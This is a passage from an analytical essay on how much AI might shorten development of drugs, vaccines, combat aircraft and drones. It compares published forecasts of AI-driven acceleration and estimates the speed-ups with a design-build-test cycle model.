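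A surrogate endpoint is an early measurement used in place of the outcome patients care about. In HIV trials, researchers measure the amount of virus in the blood instead of waiting for people to fall ill, so they can learn within a year whether a drug works. But a drug can improve the surrogate and still harm patients. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which are associated with sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but a trial in 1989 found that patients taking two of these drugs were more than twice as likely to die as those on placebo.

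A surrogate is thus another test, done in people, with its own predictive validity. AI could find better surrogates by searching scans and blood samples for early signs of later illness. To confirm a new surrogate, researchers need data from trials that followed patients to the final outcome. For diseases with many past trials, that data may already exist.

In an adaptive trial, researchers change the plan as results arrive, according to rules they set beforehand. They can drop a dose that isn't working or add a new drug to a trial that is already running. Britain's RECOVERY trial used this approach to test several COVID-19 treatments side by side. It enrolled its first patient in March 2020 and by June had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. The trial was also fast because hospitals were full of patients and it measured deaths within 28 days.

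Simulated control groups could reduce the number of patients on placebo. A cautious version keeps a real control group and uses past data to predict how each patient would do without the drug. If the predictions have a correlation $\rho$ with real outcomes, the trial needs only $1-\rho^2$ times as many patients, so a correlation of 0.5 reduces the number by a quarter. Baser (2026), in *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2*, notes that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) accepted such a method in 2022.

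Replacing the control group entirely is riskier. In one comparison that Baser cites, researchers tried to reproduce how long cancer patients in a real control group went without their disease getting worse. One method gave a typical time within the real group's margin of error in 89–98% of attempts, while a neural network did so in only 7–38%. Even with a perfect simulation, researchers would still have to follow the patients who take the drug for the full period.

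AI already saves time on paperwork. One company reported that AI cut the time needed to write the first draft of a trial report from 180 hours to 80. Baser warns that all such figures for regulatory writing come from companies that sell or use the tools, without a proper comparison. The reported savings also amount to days or weeks in a process that takes ten years.

### The COVID-19 vaccines

The COVID-19 vaccines are the best evidence that drug development can go much faster. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on about January 11, 2020. Moderna and its partners at the US National Institutes of Health settled on a design two days later, gave the vaccine to the first volunteer on March 16, and began a Phase III trial with 30,000 people in July. The FDA authorised it for emergency use on December 18. Designing the vaccine instantly would have shortened the project, which took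 a little over 11 months, by only two days.

The two-day design was possible because scientists had spent years studying related coronaviruses. They already knew that the virus's spike protein was a good target, and they knew how to hold it in the right shape. They had worked on delivering vaccines as messenger RNA for even longer.

Money and overlapping stages saved much of the rest. Companies normally wait for the results of one phase before paying for the next. The US government committed more than \$10 billion to several vaccines, so companies could start each phase early and build up production before they knew whether the vaccines worked. Companies also ran some animal tests alongside the first trials, and regulators read results as they arrived. Like the leaders of the Manhattan Project, the government accepted that some of the money might be wasted.

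Covid-19 vaccine trials were also fast because the virus was spreading widely. A vaccine trial ends when enough volunteers have caught the disease to compare the vaccine and placebo groups. In Moderna's trial, 185 people on placebo and 11 on the vaccine fell ill within a few months. If infections had been ten times rarer, the trial would have needed about ten times as many people or ten times as long. When Zika spread through the Americas in 2015 and 2016, scientists designed vaccines quickly, but the outbreak faded before a trial could show whether they prevented infection.

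Most diseases have none of these advantages. Governments could spend billions and overlap the phases of an Alzheimer's trial, but patients would still decline at the same pace. A company that starts Phase III early also takes a much bigger risk, because only about a third of drugs pass Phase II. Speed on this scale is therefore most realistic for vaccines against fast-spreading infections that resemble known ones. HIV still has no vaccine after four decades and a great deal of money, which shows how much the biology matters.

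Even 30,000 volunteers were too few to reveal heart inflammation, a rare side effect of the messenger-RNA vaccines that mostly affects young men. It became clear only after millions of people had been vaccinated. Regulators correctly expected the benefits to far outweigh such harms, but they could accept the risk because the disease was killing thousands of people a day. They would be less willing to do so for a mild illness.

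### What regulators changed in 2025 and 2026

Regulators do not need to trust an AI that designs a molecule, because the trials test the molecule. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 explicitly excludes AI used in discovery. It covers AI that produces evidence about a drug's safety or effects, and asks companies to show that the AI is reliable enough for the decision that depends on it. Baser reports that the guidance was still a draft in September 2026, although the agency had received more than 500 applications with AI components since 2016. In January 2026 the FDA and the EMA published ten general principles for using AI in drug development, none of which removes a required trial.

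The FDA also gave its staff an AI assistant, Elsa, in June 2025. Japan's regulator has appointed a chief AI officer, according to Roland. Reading applications faster helps, but review takes up only a small part of the total development time.

Other changes could save more time. In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to replace some animal tests of antibodies with computer models and human tissue, which might also predict effects in people more accurately. That June it created a voucher program, promising selected companies a decision in one to two months instead of 10 to 12. In February 2026 its leaders said that approval would normally require one good Phase III trial with supporting evidence, instead of the traditional two. Companies often run the two trials at the same time, so requiring only one is more likely to reduce costs and the number of patients needed than to shorten development.

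The FDA has been most willing to accept evidence from only a few patients when a disease is very rare. In early 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a gene-editing therapy made for him alone, about six months after starting work on it. The FDA had taken a week to approve their request to use it. In November 2025 the agency's leaders proposed a regular route for such treatments. Success in a few patients could be enough for approval if scientists understand exactly how the therapy works. This approach is hard to extend to common diseases, where a drug's effect is usually too small to see without a large trial.

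Suppose an ordinary drug benefited from all the time savings that seem possible without changing how its disease behaves. Instant discovery would save 4.5 years, closing the gaps between trials would save 17 months, and cutting the review to two months would save about eight months. Halving enrolment in each of three trials would save another two years. Development would then take about seven years instead of 15.5, making it 2.2 times as fast. Most of the remaining time would be spent on safety tests, the rest of the enrolment, and observing patients while they take the drug.

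## Forecasts of the overall speed-up, compared

Forecasts of how much AI will speed up technology run from slow change over decades to science-fiction inventions within two years. Six of them cover most of that range.

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discusses the good that AI could do, above all in biology. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote about military power in 2024. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Moorhouse, considers technology as a whole. *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes in detail how superintelligence might arrive. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster quoted by Epoch AI, expects the fastest change, while the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the slowest in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

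| Forecast | AI it assumes | Claim | Treatment of physical testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2024 | A "country of geniuses in a datacenter" | 50–100 years of progress in biology within 5–10 years | Some slow experiments are unavoidable, but many can run in parallel |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Billions of automated scientists and engineers | A century of military technology in under a decade | Mentions possible frictions without estimating them |
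| MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025 | AI that matches human researchers and keeps improving | A century of technology in a decade, more likely than not | Raises the research effort needed by a factor of ten |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Superintelligence around the end of 2027 | Robot factories on a large scale from 2028 | Factory conversion takes months |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | Capable tools that people control | Large effects over decades | Safe real-world trials limit the pace |
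| Cotra, quoted in 2026 | A vast population of superhuman agents | Molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two | None in the quoted passage |

Some of these claims measure how fast a whole field progresses, and others measure how long a single project takes. A field can progress ten times faster without any project finishing sooner. For example, ten times as many laboratories, each as slow as today's, could produce ten times as many drugs a year, but patients would still wait 15.5 years for the first of them.

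### Ten times faster biology

Amodei's main argument concerns discoveries that give biologists new tools, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He guesses that biologists make about one a year, and that together they account for more than half of the field's progress. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than the number of experiments. Many could also have been made years earlier. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. Most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so large numbers of AI biologists could pursue them at the same time. Amodei thinks they would then come at least ten times as often.

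Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, because that would require people to get too many slow experiments and new instruments right the first time. In the cycle model's terms, Amodei expects a minimum for $k(b+t)$, the time spent building and testing, but sees no such limit on the number of projects running at once.

Amodei thinks clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so only a huge trial can detect the benefit. A drug that works very well might take about a year from start to finish, which would allow a few attempts within the decade. The rule for trial size supports part of this, since a drug with twice the effect needs only a quarter as many patients.

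Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), objects that a drug's chance of success is separate from the time it takes to prove that it works. For osteoporosis, which weakens the bones, researchers can test drugs in a rat that predicts human results unusually well, and 83.7% of Phase III trials succeed, compared with 57.8% across all diseases. Yet only two drugs are in late-stage development. Researchers have to wait for enough participants to break a bone, so a Phase III trial typically follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs \$500 million to \$1 billion.

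Measuring bone density instead of fractures would be much quicker, but the effort to get regulators to accept this took 12 years. Teslo blames scattered data, weak funding and an opaque approval process more than the science. Some of these delays are clearly avoidable. In Australia, most early trials need only an ethics committee's approval and a notice to the regulator, and people in the industry told Teslo that such trials start about twice as fast there as in the US.

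Teslo is probably right about how long a single osteoporosis drug would take, but Amodei could still be nearly right about the number of new drugs. At the success rates in Paul and colleagues' table, companies put 8.6 drugs into Phase I for each one they launch. If AI picked only drugs that worked, the same number of Phase I trials would yield 8.6 times as many medicines. But companies would then have to run more than five times as many of the large Phase III trials. Amodei raises a similar worry in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), where he predicts that the approval pipeline "will get jammed up".

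Amodei has kept to roughly the same timescale since 2024. In September 2026 he said that curing most diseases within five to ten years was possible if AI could help at every stage of biomedical research, according to Sina's *Anthropic CEO：AI有望在未来10年内“治愈大多数疾病”* (2026). Mion's *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (2026) reports that the occasion was the discovery, by Anthropic's model Claude, of a molecular machine that may offer a new way to edit genes. The 2024 essay relies on discoveries of this kind, and this one is some evidence that AI can make them more common, but it is not evidence about trials.

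In November, Amodei told potential investors in Anthropic that four diseases could stop being major unsolved problems in less than ten years, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026). The forecast period in the 2024 essay would begin only when sufficiently powerful AI arrived.

Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) describes partnerships with six organisations and the company's own work on rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy. Rare diseases are a sensible place to start, because the FDA has been most willing to accept small trials for them. For the same reason, success there would be weaker evidence that AI can speed up drug development for heart disease or Alzheimer's.

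### A century of technology in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort roughly by the number of human researchers who could do the same work. It grows about 25-fold a year, because the computing needed to run a model of given ability falls tenfold each year and the computing available for running models grows 2.5-fold. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. In the standard economic model they use, ideas get harder to find and researchers partly duplicate each other's work, and a century of progress in a decade requires total research effort to rise roughly 600-fold to 1,000-fold. Even in their conservative scenario, it rises ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers.

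They raise the requirement by another factor of ten, to 10,000-fold, to allow for physical experiments. This seems to be the weakest step, because it assumes that extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. Under Amdahl's law, a project that spends a third of its time on tests that AI cannot shorten can go at most three times faster, whether research effort rises 10,000-fold or ten-million-fold.

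MacAskill and Moorhouse make a better argument, that overall progress is an average across fields. They expect drug development and high-energy physics to speed up less than mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and think the fast fields could supply a century of progress even if medicine made none. If half of all fields went twice as fast and the other half 18 times as fast, the arithmetic mean of the speed-ups would be 10, but the harmonic mean, which Jones's main case uses, would be only 3.6. Which average is more appropriate depends on how often a technology needs progress in both kinds of field, as a new fighter aircraft does because it needs both software and an engine.

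In *AI 2027*, superintelligence gains physical power through factories. The scenario draws on the Second World War, when American car makers converted their plants to build aircraft and tanks within a few years, and supposes that superintelligent managers could do this faster. The wartime conversion is a good precedent for production but a weaker one for new technology. Ford's Willow Run plant, for example, built the B-24 bomber, which another company had designed and first flown in 1939. Forethought likewise expects physical industry to start growing explosively only after AI has improved dramatically, and to grow more slowly than AI does.

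Cotra's forecast leaves the least time for testing. The best reason to believe it is that AI agents would keep developing more capable successors, so the engineers would be far better at the end of the second year than at the start of the first. Epoch AI thinks such rapid improvement is quite plausible, but doubts that a shortage of brilliant workers is the only obstacle to these technologies. A two-year project has time for 24 rounds of building and testing if each round takes a month, but only four if each takes six months. Nobody knows how many rounds molecular nanotechnology needs. A spacecraft travelling at nearly the speed of light would take more than four years to reach the nearest star, so its makers could not test an arrival within two years.

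Narayanan and Kapoor separate three steps that other forecasts often treat as one: inventing an AI method, building a useful product with it, and getting people to adopt the product. They give the example of the electric motor, which factories took about 40 years to gain much from because owners had to rebuild their plants and reorganise the work. In dangerous settings, developers also have to learn from real use without causing too much harm, which is why companies have introduced self-driving cars gradually.

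Airliner certification fits this view well. Wartime experience fits it less well, since Ukraine now approves drones far faster than it did in peacetime. Amodei also told Patel that large companies are adopting Anthropic's coding tool much faster than they usually adopt new technology, though not instantly. This is evidence against slow adoption in general, but an airline cannot try an uncertified wing the way a programmer can try new software in an afternoon.

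### Superweapons and a lead of a few months

Aschenbrenner's main evidence is the 1991 Gulf War. A US-led coalition, with weapons perhaps 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. If superintelligence could produce decades of military progress in a few years, a country that had it a year or two before its rivals might have the same advantage. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of only months could be decisive if AI improves quickly enough.

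The Gulf War shows that better weapons can matter a great deal, but the coalition already had those weapons in service, in large numbers and with trained crews. The F-117 stealth aircraft, for example, had first flown ten years earlier. A country with brilliant designs but no finished weapons would not have had the same advantage.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call superintelligence "a way to fast-track all future military innovation" and warn that it could yield a "superweapon". A lesser superweapon would let one state overpower others without upsetting nuclear deterrence, while a greater one would also remove rivals' ability to strike back and give that state a monopoly on power. Their examples include a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, new kinds of drones, a way of finding submarines anywhere in the ocean, and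 a complete defence against ballistic missiles. They do not estimate how long any of these would take to test or produce.

These capabilities would take vastly different amounts of time to develop. A cyberweapon is mostly software, so its makers could test much of it on copies of the target's systems and would need no factory. Amodei's example of a sudden national-security advantage is also a cyber one. Tracking every submarine would presumably require many sensors at sea. A missile defence needs interceptors, and even the 299 successful trials needed to show that an interceptor works 99% of the time would fall far short of proving a complete defence against a large attack.

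Lavelle, in the essay for the Modern War Institute, agrees that AI could cut the time military innovation takes from decades to weeks, but disagrees about which countries would benefit. Lavelle argues that if many countries have good AI, the advantage goes to those with the laboratories, test ranges and factories to use it. Lavelle therefore wants the US to build factories that can switch quickly between designs, and to keep them busy by ordering cheap weapons that it replaces often. Lavelle also wants the US to start producing drones before their software is ready, and to connect every aircraft, ship and patrol by satellite so that designers get results from the field within seconds.

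These two arguments are compatible, because Hendrycks and colleagues describe what a large enough lead in AI might make possible, while Lavelle explains what a country would need in order to use that lead. Lavelle also doubts that the US can count on a lead, because the Chinese company DeepSeek nearly matched OpenAI's best reasoning model soon after OpenAI pioneered this type of model.

In *AI 2027*, the leading company's rivals start three to nine months behind. A government with that lead would have to test and produce a weapon within those months to have it to itself while its rivals still have worse AI. If the weapon takes five years, the rivals will have equally good AI for more than four of them. The leader might still finish a few months ahead, but the rivals would have had years to copy the weapon, prepare a defence or overtake the leader.

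A rival with better test ranges could overtake the leading country. With instant design, the leader would finish the missile component described earlier in 40 months, mostly because it waits six months for each flight test. A rival that got the same AI six months later but waited only one month for each flight would need 15 months. It would finish in month 21, more than a year and a half before the leader.

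Long test programmes are also hard to hide. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that states facing a possible superweapon might sabotage the project or attack its data centres before it succeeds. Years of visible flight tests would give those states warning and time to act. The most worrying leads are therefore in weapons that need little physical testing, which would give rivals the least time to respond.

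### Estimating one technology at a time

In July 2026 Epoch AI complained that almost nobody estimates how long AI would take to develop any particular technology. It proposed a method with three steps:

1. Choose a technology and define it concretely, such as a probe that can land in another star system, build copies of itself and send them onward.
2. State some assumptions about the AI, such as how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what machines they can control.
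3. Estimate how long that AI would take to develop the technology, or what resources it would need.

Epoch AI argues that this is more informative than forecasting economic growth, because a hundredfold rise in output would not show whether anyone had built a particular weapon.

One objection is that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. Epoch AI responds by modeling something weaker, such as a billion AIs that each match the best human experts. If they could build the technology within a few years, smarter AIs surely could too. But the model cannot rule out that a superintelligence would succeed in that time where the expert AIs failed.

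Another objection is that such calculations have a poor record. As a counterexample, Epoch AI cites Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who calculated in 1903 that liquid fuels could carry a rocket into space, 41 years before any rocket got there. It concedes that it picked successful examples. Even this successful calculation could not be used to predict how long the work would take, because that depended on how many engines had to fail first.

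Epoch AI could find only one public study in this style, Damon Binder's work on solar power, *The AI industrial explosion part 4* (2026). Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, asks how fast a solar power system could reproduce itself if robots did all the work. The main quantity is the energy payback time, the time a system takes to produce the energy used to make it. Using US industrial data, Binder calculates an energy payback time of about 1.6 years for present-day solar power.

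Binder then designs a system for rapid growth. The panels last one year instead of 25, so they need much less protective material. Including batteries and 1,000-kilometre power lines, the system generates as much energy as it took to make in about ten days. The doubling time is about 16 days after adding the energy to build the factories and the delays in making and assembling everything. Across four versions of the design, the doubling time is between about ten days and a month, even when each transfer of materials adds a delay of up to 12 days.

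Binder's study carefully estimates how fast people could multiply a finished technology, but not how long the technology would take to develop. It explicitly allows for decades of engineering advances and relies on perovskite solar cells of a kind that no company yet makes on a large scale. So the study covers Epoch AI's first two steps and the half of the third that concerns resources. It doesn't estimate how many design-build-test cycles are needed to get from today's panels to the ones it relies on.

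Testing panels for several weeks might be enough to start, because in an economy that doubles 22 times a year, each batch only has to survive long enough to help build the next. Proving in ordinary weather that a panel lasts a year would take a year. Binder also warns that robots and computer chips, which have longer supply chains, may hold up growth more than energy does. AI Frontiers' *Damon Binder* reports that in other work, Binder calculates from US industry data that output could double about once a year if machines did all the work, even without new technology.

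### A drone, a combat aircraft and a drug

The cycle model can give rough, illustrative estimates for three less exotic products. The total times below come from real projects, but nobody has published the number of cycles or the length of each step, so those are guesses that fit the totals. In each pair, the left number is for today and the right number is about the best that the evidence supports.

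| | Small drone (weeks) | Crewed combat aircraft (months) | New drug (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycles, $k$ | 5 → 2 | 4 → 2 | 6 → 2 |
| Design per cycle, $d$ | 3 → 0 | 12 → 0 | 6 → 0 |
| Building per cycle, $b$ | 2 → 1 | 10 → 5 | 1 → 0.5 |
| Testing per cycle, $t$ | 1 → 0.5 | 8 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Qualification, $q$ | 4 → 2 | 42 → 21 | 132 → 83 |
| Total today | 34 weeks | 13.5 years | 15.5 years |
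| Low gain: only design becomes instant | 19 weeks | 9.5 years | 12.5 years |
| High gain: every change | 5 weeks | 3.3 years | 7.2 years |

The drone's total time today is consistent with that of LUCAS, the American attack drone that went from contract to combat in less than a year. Its best-case qualification time is two weeks, which is how quickly Ukraine can now approve a drone.

The aircraft's total time is close to the 13.8 years the F-35 took from development contract to service. The 42 months of qualification for the aircraft roughly match the time between the B-21's first flight and its planned arrival at base. The best case is optimistic, but Lockheed's P-80 and SR-71 were built and entered service that quickly.

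For the drug, the cycles represent the laboratory search for a molecule. Instant design cuts this search from 54 months to 18, as at Insilico. Qualification covers safety tests in animals, clinical trials and the regulator's review. The best case for qualification, 83 months, includes all the savings described at the end of the previous section.

The next table shows how much each change speeds up the project when nothing else changes.

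| Change | Small drone | Combat aircraft | New drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant design | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Fewer cycles | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Building and testing in half the time | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Shorter qualification | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| All four | 6.8 | 4.2 | 2.2 |

The number of cycles matters most for the drone and the aircraft, so an AI that foresees faults helps more than one that only produces designs faster. Disagreements about these products are therefore largely about simulation and judgement. Qualification matters most for the drug, so most of the schedule would remain even if an AI designed a perfect molecule on the first day.

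These results depend on the setting as well as the product. If a peacetime government took a year to approve the drone, as Ukraine's did at best before 2022, the project would take 82 weeks today, and instant design would make it only 1.2 times as fast. The drug estimate is less sensitive. Replacing IQVIA's 10 years with OpenAI's average of nearly 7.5 years for clinical trials would raise the gain from instant design only from 1.24 to 1.3.

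Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast is closest to the low-gain row, in which design gets much faster but institutions work as they do now. Human checks on each design would lower those gains further, and the model leaves out the years customers may take to adopt a finished product.

Aschenbrenner's forecast implies a tenfold speed-up for each weapon, if it applies to weapons individually. The small drone could roughly achieve this if one prototype were enough, because the project would then take three and a half weeks, almost ten times less than today. The combat aircraft would have to be ready in about 16 months to achieve the same speed-up. Even with a single prototype and the best-case times for building and testing, that would leave seven months for qualification, less than even the SR-71 had between its first flight and entering service. Aschenbrenner's forecast is therefore much more plausible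 if future wars depend mainly on software and cheap uncrewed weapons.

For a drug, a tenfold speed-up means about 19 months from start to approval. In the best case, laboratory work takes three of those months, leaving 16 months for the remaining steps, which now take 11 years. Amodei's figure of about a year would leave nine months. Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine was that fast, but few diseases offer the same advantages. A very effective psoriasis drug might come close, since doctors can see the results within months, but an osteoporosis drug could not unless regulators accepted a measure that can be taken much earlier than fracture rates.

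If most drugs still took seven years, only those started in the first three years of Amodei's decade would reach patients within it, and there would be no time for a second attempt. AI could still fill the pipeline with ten times as many good drugs, but patients would see most of the benefit in the following decade.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's average is consistent with a fourfold speed-up for aircraft and a twofold one for drugs, as long as other fields speed up by much more than ten times. The forecast in *AI 2027* depends largely on whether a robot is more like the drone or the aircraft. A robot carries no crew and a broken prototype costs little, so its makers could repeat design and test cycles quickly, but a new factory takes longer to build than a drone.

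Of the forecasts compared here, Cotra's requires the most extreme assumptions. To develop a radically new technology in two years, AI would have to keep each round of building and testing to a few weeks, succeed within a few dozen rounds, and face almost no qualification at the end. Software often meets all three conditions. Among the physical products described here, only Ukraine's small drones come close, and they are built mostly from existing parts.
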